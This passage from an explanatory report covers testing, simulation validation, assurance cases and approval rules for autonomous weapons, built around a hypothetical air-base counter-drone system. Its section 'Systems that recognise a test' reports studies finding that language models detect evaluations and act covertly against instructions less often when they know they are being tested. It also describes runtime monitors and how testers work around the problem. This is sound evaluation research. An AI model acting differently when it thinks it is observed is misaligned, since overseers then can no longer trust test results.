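| Decision software | Run the real code and compare its outputs with those from live flights | Inputs that the simulated sensors never produce |
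| Operators | Put real crews at consoles and on the range | Months of boredom, fear, and habits formed in service |
| The enemy's present equipment | Fly captured or copied drones | Models that nobody has captured |
| The enemy's future tactics | No live comparison is possible | Nearly everything |

The physics is the easiest part to check because the same drone behaves in much the same way on every flight, whatever the testers hope to find. When the simulation and a real flight disagree, engineers can normally trace the cause and correct it.

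The team has no validated model of operators to draw on, but it can check narrower claims about them. If the operator model assumes a hold-fire order takes 4 to 8 seconds, the team can time 30 crew members at mock-up consoles and compare the distribution of their times with the model's. It can then time some of them on the range, to see whether people react the same way at consoles as they do beside a real launcher. In both comparisons, the crew members know they are taking part in a test. Helmer and colleagues call for testing to continue throughout a system's life and to be repeated, in the theatre of operations if necessary, when the context of use changes.

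The enemy is the hardest part of a simulation to check against reality. Under Instruction 5000.61, the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency is the final validation authority for models of foreign forces. This makes one office responsible and stops a developer from inventing a convenient opponent. The agency may know how fast a drone flies and how many the enemy owns, but it has no data on how the enemy will react to a weapon it has never faced. The Department of Defense acknowledges in its guidebook that simulations of future threats rest on substantial supposition by experts and that evaluation will often be largely qualitative. It asks for a written record of those judgements and their basis, so that others can see what they are relying on.

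#### Substitutes for a live enemy

Intelligence is much better evidence of what the enemy can do than of what it will choose to do. If the enemy has three launchers that each hold 12 drones, a simulation with raids of up to 36 drones covers the largest raid it can launch from them at once. But estimates of these numbers can be out of date by the time the weapon is in use.

Data from past combat show what a real enemy did when it was trying to win. The guidebook describes a nine-level scale for the authority of comparison data, with expert judgement at level 1, live system tests at level 8 and real-world operational data at level 9. But combat data are authoritative only for the battle they came from. Drones that flew straight at an older defence may have done so because that defence couldn't stop them. The Patriot crews of 2003, who had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, illustrate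 the danger of preparing for the last war. The scheme that uses this scale also scores how much of the intended use the data cover, and data from a fight against a different weapon should score low on that measure.

An independent red team, like a trained attacker, can prove that an attack works but can't prove that no working attack exists. Red-team members usually come from the same military as the weapon's crew and may share the crew's ideas about which tactics are sensible. Trained attackers have different blind spots, so it makes sense to use both.

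In sensitivity analysis, the team varies its assumptions, as it did for the neighbouring state's reactions. This shows which facts about the enemy matter but adds no information about the enemy. If the base stays within its limits against every simulated raid of up to 12 drones and breaks them at 13, intelligence officers only have to judge whether the enemy could send 13. The method can't vary a factor that nobody put into the simulation, such as drones that land outside the fence and wait for morning.

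None of these validates a model of the enemy the way range flights validate a model of a radar. The team should therefore report the share of drones stopped in each simulated attack, rather than a single figure for how well the base will do in a war, which would require knowledge of the enemy that nobody has.

### Systems that recognise a test

All these comparisons assume that the weapon behaves the same in a test as in the field, apart from differences caused by its surroundings. Even simple software can break this assumption by detecting a test and behaving differently during it. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted to installing software in diesel cars that recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. A developer who wanted a weapon to pass could do something similar, which is another reason for testers to demand access to the code.

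Language models can detect tests without being programmed to. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, meaning that if given one test and one real case, it would rate the test as more test-like 83 per cent of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and a human comparison group scored 0.92. Both models and people did better on transcripts of an AI carrying out tasks with tools than on ordinary chats.

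Recognising a test is a problem when it changes a model's behaviour, and Schoen and colleagues (2025) found in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* that it does. They measured how often models acted covertly against their instructions, and reported causal evidence that models did so less when they were aware of an evaluation and more when they were not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. Newer models have since replaced those in the 2025 study, and none of this work tested a weapon.

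The classifier at the air base almost certainly has no such ability. It receives a radar track and a camera image and returns a label. It may still do better on simulated images because they are cleaner, but this is the ordinary simulation-to-reality gap, which range flights will reveal.

A firing policy trained in a simulator can come to depend on a cue that exists only there, even though it has no concept of a test. For example, every simulated raid might begin within ten minutes of the weapon being switched on. Testers can look for such cues by training a separate program to tell simulated recordings from real ones. If that program succeeds, the weapon's software could in principle use the same difference, so engineers should identify it.

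The problem is serious when a language model assigns targets, directs a group of drones or advises the commander on whether to fire, because the text it reads may reveal that it is being tested. Clues include a tidy scenario, a fictional country or a mission with an obvious moral dilemma. If the model is careful only when it detects a simulation, more runs don't help, and even 30,000 without a wrongful launch give no upper bound on the rate of wrongful launches in the field.

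Testers can make it harder for the model to detect a test by replaying recorded messages from real operations instead of writing scenarios. They can also run the same case twice, once with a statement that it is an exercise and once without, and compare the decisions. Different decisions are a clear warning that the model may act differently in real operations, but matching decisions are weaker evidence that it won't, because it may have recognised the test both times. Testers can get firmer results for the parts of the system around the model. For example, if a simple separate program blocks every launch outside the authorised hours and area, they can check that program on its own, and it will work the same way whether or not the model thinks it is being tested.

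## Using the results to decide on fielding

Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, distinguish the decision to field a system from testing, which produces data, and from evaluation, which judges the data against stated criteria. Whoever decides whether to field the base-defence system weighs the evaluation alongside operational need, cost and schedule. This person usually works outside the test organisation and won't have read the logs of 30,000 encounters, so the team has to explain what the results support and under which conditions.

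One way to use the results to decide on fielding is to build an assurance case, which consists of claims about the weapon, evidence for them, and an argument for why the test evidence supports claims about the weapon in service. Richard and colleagues are most concerned when the claims and evidence look sound but nobody has examined the argument.

### An assurance case for the air base

The table lists five narrow claims, because no set of tests could show that the system is safe in every place and season and against every enemy. The first two claims cover airliners and friendly drones separately, because the limit on wrongful engagements applies to each kind of aircraft. The results are illustrative, and most come from the earlier examples.

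| Claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt | Limit on use |
|---|---|---|---|
| It rarely fires on airliners | No wrongful launch in 30,000 live encounters with the launcher disconnected, but 4 airliners hit per 100 simulated attacks down the corridor | Nobody attacked during the live encounters | The crew arms the system only when the corridor is empty |
| It rarely fires on friendly drones | 10 wrongful launches in 1,000 simulated encounters with drones whose transponders were dead | Red may jam working transponders | Friendly drones land or leave before the crew arms the system |
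| It stops when told | No late launch after 3,000 simulated hold-fire orders | The operator may give the order too late | A trained operator is on duty, and the software gives ten seconds' notice of each launch |
| It keeps to its area and hours | No breach in any run | The stored map may contain an error | A separate monitor blocks launches outside them |
| It stops at least 90 of every 100 hostile drones | 90 to 95 per 100 stopped in simulated raids of up to 12 drones, and 17 of 20 stopped live | Larger raids and new tactics | The commander keeps other defences ready for larger raids |

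For airliners, the argument is that the live encounters involved the same radar, software and traffic as real service will. This holds only for quiet nights, and the simulation shows that the danger comes during attacks. The team can therefore claim that the system meets the limit when the corridor is empty, but not that it does so in a raid while airliners are landing.

The result for friendly drones is 100 times worse than the limit allows. The commander can still field the weapon if she keeps those drones away from it, but the base then loses its own patrols while the weapon is armed.

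Each limit on use also changes the battle, so the team has to simulate it against an attacker who adapts. Suppose a hostile drone and an airliner come within 5 kilometres at the same moment, and the system has to hold fire until the airliner lands about 70 seconds later. By then the drone is about 2,100 metres from the fence, and ten seconds' notice before the launch lets it get 400 metres closer. The team has to check whether the system still stops 90 of 100 drones from about 1,700 metres, because the attacker will soon learn to time attacks to the airline timetable.

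A runtime monitor is a small program, separate from the decision software, that checks the weapon while it operates. At the air base, it could work as follows:

1. The decision software sends a launch command.
2. The monitor checks the time on its own clock and compares the target's position and the interceptor's planned path with a stored map.
3. It checks that the corridor is empty and that the operator has not ordered the system to hold fire.
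4. If any check fails, it keeps the firing circuit open, so the missile can't launch, and records the attempt.

Engineers can test the monitor's few fixed rules much more thoroughly than an image classifier. But the monitor can't distinguish a friendly drone from a hostile one, and if it takes positions from the same radar, it repeats the radar's errors. Its designers also have to decide whether the launcher locks or stays free to fire when the monitor crashes. Locking gives red a reason to crash the monitor, but if the launcher can still fire, nothing enforces the limits.

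### What the US directive requires

The Department of Defense's January 2023 directive requires realistic testing of every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon, regardless of how the department buys it. The tests must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works against adversaries who adapt, and must include analysis of unanticipated emergent behaviour. The directive sets no maximum failure rate, so a figure such as 1 in 10,000 has to come from elsewhere. It makes one of the under secretaries responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability.

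Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials, first before formal development and again before fielding. In the first review, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff check that the design allows appropriate human judgement over the use of force and accounts for risks to anyone who is not a target. They also check that there is a plan for testing.

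Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment takes the place of the one for research and engineering. The three officials then verify, among other things, that:

- testers have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including possible enemy action
- engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour
- someone is monitoring changes in its surroundings, data and use that could make it fail
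- lawyers have completed their review.

The directive exempts several kinds of weapon from these two reviews, including semi-autonomous weapons and operator-supervised systems that engage objects such as drones and missiles to defend staffed bases against a sudden or massed attack. The base-defence system appears to fit the second description, so it could enter service without either senior review. It would still need testing and a legal review, and officials would have to document the reason for the exemption.

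To qualify for the directive's exemption, a weapon must be supervised by an operator who can intervene before unacceptable damage occurs. In the simulated engagement described earlier, the interceptor launched two seconds after the software labelled a friendly drone hostile, and the operator's order came four seconds after that. With ten seconds' notice, her order would have come in time. Simulation can therefore help to show whether a weapon qualifies for the exemption.

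The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need. The waiver clause doesn't cover the testing requirements, which are in a different section.

After the first operational tests, testers must check that any further change to the weapon hasn't weakened critical safety features. The department wants them to use simulation for this whenever feasible. They also have to look for new operating states. For example, an update might add a mode in which the air base's software fires on fast drones without waiting for a second sensor. That mode would need its own tests, and a change in how the weapon switches between modes may require a new operational test of the whole system.

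A modified version of a weapon that went through senior review needs another senior review if it falls outside the earlier approval. This can happen when its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets, or the countermeasures expected from the enemy, have changed substantially.

Outsiders can't tell how strictly officials apply these rules. A Pentagon spokesperson quoted in DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) still described the department as sharing little information. So there is no public record of how much simulation evidence reviewers accept in place of live tests.

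### Whether the directive is still current

At a Senate hearing on 19 May 2026, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said the directive "absolutely needs updating". According to The Cipher Brief, he cited the threat from adversaries and lessons from Iran. He mentioned autonomous mine-hunting in the Strait of Hormuz and a space-based interceptor meant to hit a missile within 90 seconds of launch. He also wanted policy to account for different levels of risk and expected it to change more often.

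The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, ordered an updated directive by 3 September. No update seems to have become public by early December 2026, so the January 2023 text is still the latest available. The department may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued an update without disclosing it publicly. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the department revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without public disclosure.

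The memorandum doesn't specify which requirements should change. Its general policy calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and for rigorous testing, evaluation, validation and verification. It gave officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing national security AI. Those methods could matter as much to testers as the directive, because they may determine how much evidence is enough to field a system.

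### Pressure for speed

In late September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum to speed up approvals of counter-drone weapons, the kind of system in the air base example. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, which reproduces the department's announcement, sets out the main rules:

- Officials treat delay as an operational risk.
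- They reuse relevant approvals and test data from comparable cases.
- They grant interim, conditional or time-limited approvals when testing supports a low or manageable risk.
- The services don't repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk.
- Lawyers generally finish their reviews within 10 days of receiving the information they need.
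- If an official hasn't decided within 30 days, the requester notifies the secretary's office.

Reusing test data makes sense when the conditions that produced them are the same. Suppose commanders at a second base, on the coast, want the same weapon. The delay between a hold-fire order and the launcher's response should carry over because the equipment is identical, but the rate of wrongful launches doesn't, since the coast has gulls and different air traffic. Someone also has to decide whether a retrained image classifier still counts as the same configuration, because if it does, the weapon's behaviour can change without a new safety review.

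Interim approvals fit well with an assurance case. The air base could receive approval to use the system for three months, only when the corridor is empty, while the team studies attacks among airliners.

The incentives for officials are more worrying. An official who refuses a request has to send written reasons to a Pentagon task force, Joint Interagency Task Force 401. The announcement mentions no such requirement for approvals. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a corrected version of the memorandum, dated 5 November, tells officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". Delay does carry a risk, and recording it is reasonable. But if officials don't record the risk of fielding in the same way, the file will cover only the risks of delay or denial.

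The corrected version also drops a sentence that would have had a deputy general counsel help coordinate a fielding review. Completed legal reviews now go to the department's lawyers through the task force's legal adviser. The Pentagon didn't immediately explain the change. When it announced the original version, it stressed that existing rules on operational use still applied and that nothing in the memorandum authorised breaking the law or compromising safety.

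Fewer people are now available to check the tests. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office of the director of operational test and evaluation cut to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous staff, and ended its contractor support. The department described some of the office's work as redundant, and the services' own test agencies still run the trials. But under the 2023 directive, the office sets standards for realistic testing, judges whether weapons under its oversight meet them, and directs retesting after changes. It also needs analysts with enough time to check simulations independently and find what a developer missed.

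Another proposal could weaken that independence further. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that a Senate bill would create an autonomous warfare command with authority over its own operational tests. The command's testers would know the operators' needs well, but they would work for the organisation that wants the weapons. Hegseth plans a similar Autonomous Warfare Command, which should reach initial capability by 1 October 2027, according to Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

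### Legal reviews, the UK and the UN talks

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, requires member states to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. The UK is a party to the protocol, but the US is not. US policy still requires legal reviews, and the 2023 directive applies them to modified autonomous weapons as well as new ones.

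Lawyers conducting an Article 36 review need test results that show how often a weapon fires on the wrong object, and under which conditions, to judge whether it can distinguish military targets from civilians. Article 36 doesn't prescribe a method or an acceptable error rate, and states rarely publish their reviews. Two countries could therefore test the same weapon, get the same results and reach different conclusions.

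Since 2022 the UK's stated policy has been that weapons must not identify, select and attack targets without human involvement suited to the context. That involvement can mean supervising the weapon or setting its limits in advance, so a person doesn't necessarily have to approve every shot. British military safety standards require a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. So a British team would have to write something like the air base's assurance case anyway.

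A group of government experts at the UN has been negotiating a draft on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Versions from 2025, which were not binding, would ban autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. They would regulate the others, with limits on their targets, area and duration of use, and include provisions on testing and legal review. The group works by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. It was due to report to a review conference in November 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that a growing number of states and non-governmental organisations want regulation or a ban.

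### Disputes over relying on the results

A long record of simulated success can create false confidence, and an assurance case can make this worse by presenting weak evidence neatly. In 2006 a fire destroyed a British Nimrod patrol aircraft over Afghanistan and killed all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the people involved in the aircraft's safety case had assumed it was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years, and that writing the safety case had become a paperwork exercise.

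It is better to pay a second team to write the case against fielding, using the same data, than to scrap the safety case, which would not have removed that assumption. Decision-makers can also trust simulations too little. Before the release of new Patriot software, they mostly ignored simulations in which it still shot down friendly aircraft.

A hypothetical example illustrates the argument that delay leads to deaths. Suppose red sends 20 drones a month, the base's existing guns and jammers stop half of them, and the new system would stop nine in ten. Each month of delay then lets eight more drones through, or 24 over three months of further testing. Testers who ask for those three months should be able to name the faults they expect to find.

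An interim approval to use the system only when the corridor is empty would avoid part of this harm. If two-thirds of the 24 drones came at those times, the system would stop 16 of them, at least until red began attacking while airliners were landing.

Fielding a system too early can also do harm beyond the lives lost in a single mistake. Gallego warns that friendly-fire incidents could lead to restrictions on US access, bases or overflight, and that adversaries may therefore manipulate hastily fielded systems to cause such incidents. For example, an enemy who can't destroy the base's fuel store might get the base closed by tricking its defences into hitting an airliner.

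Others argue that militaries learn faster from combat than from any simulation. Project Agincourt, the Pentagon team planning the new command, wrote in an October 2026 letter that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" will determine which systems it expands and which it cuts. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* quotes the letter. Combat shows what a real enemy does, which no simulation can, and engineers can fix a fault within days if crews report it.

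Combat is a much poorer source of evidence about rare mistakes, because at 20 encounters a night the air base would need more than four years to check its limit on wrongful launches. Crews may also never learn the true identity of what they shot down, whereas a simulation always records it. When combat does reveal such a mistake, somebody has usually died, as when Patriot missiles killed airmen in 2003. Combat data are most useful for correcting an existing simulation, for example by updating red's tactics after every raid.

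This works only if someone collects the data. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, surveyed officials responsible for 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that three of the officials didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. The sample is small and some projects were at an early stage, but the people running a project can't learn much from its use in combat without plans to monitor it.

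Some objections don't depend on error rates. Someone who believes that a machine should never decide to kill a person won't change her mind after a million simulated runs without a mistake. Supporters reply that software which makes fewer mistakes than a tired crew would save lives. That answers the worry about harm, but it doesn't settle who should make the decision. The objection has less force at the air base, where the intended targets have nobody on board, than it would for a drone that targets soldiers.

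The law raises a similar difficulty, because an attack is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, and that balance changes with each attack. A simulation can estimate how often debris lands on the nearby town, but it can't determine how much risk to the town is justified by saving the fuel store. The commander makes that judgement when she arms the system, and the longer and more widely it operates, the less she can foresee about the attacks it will carry out.

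### When an approval should run out

The evidence in an assurance case comes from one version of the weapon, so it loses value as the weapon or its surroundings change. It loses value fastest with agentic systems, in which AI agents pursue goals over many steps, use tools and remember earlier work. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, whose agents are meant to scan intelligence and operational systems and offer options to commanders.

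Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices and identified eight assumptions that such systems weaken. They sort them into four groups:

- Testers can describe the system's inputs and possible behaviour well enough for a sample to represent them. An agent may choose its own sources and tools while it runs.
- The system stays as it was when they tested it. An agent with a memory can change from one week to the next without an update.
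- Results for the parts hold for the whole. Two agents can each produce a valid plan, and the plans can still conflict.
- People can supervise the system. When agents delegate tasks to one another, the operator has less time to understand and stop them.

Richard and colleagues conclude that the documented methods can't support a broad claim that an agentic command system will work as intended. They think narrower claims are possible if the methods mature. Testers could limit the system to a defined mission, judge its whole sequence of steps instead of only the final answer, enforce constraints while it runs, and measure how much its behaviour varies between runs. They leave supervision mostly for later research. This is a significant omission for anyone deciding whether to field a system, because human oversight is one of the main assurances militaries offer.

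Where testers can't produce evidence, Richard and colleagues propose managing the remaining uncertainty. Each approval would state the conditions under which it expires and name an owner for each unresolved risk. Deciding whether to field the system would then continue throughout its service, with some of the evidence coming from monitoring, new baseline tests and gradual deployment.

Their analysis excludes conventional machine learning, so it doesn't cover the air base's classifier. But expiry conditions suit that system too:

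| The approval expires if | Who checks |
|---|---|
| Engineers change the decision software or retrain the classifier | The weapon's chief engineer |
| Friendly or civil aircraft enter the area more than twice in a month while the system is armed | The base's air traffic officer |
| Red sends more than 12 drones at once or uses a new kind of decoy | The intelligence officer |
| Twelve months have passed | The official who approved the weapon |

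Assigning an owner to a risk makes it more likely that someone notices when the risk grows, provided that this person has the data and the authority to act, but it doesn't reduce the risk itself. A commander whose base is attacked every night is also unlikely to switch off her best defence when its approval expires.

The approval should therefore specify a fallback, such as a mode in which the operator selects every target herself. The team also has to test that mode before fielding. If 12 drones cross the 5-kilometre line together at 40 metres per second, they reach the fence in about two minutes, which leaves the operator roughly ten seconds for each drone.
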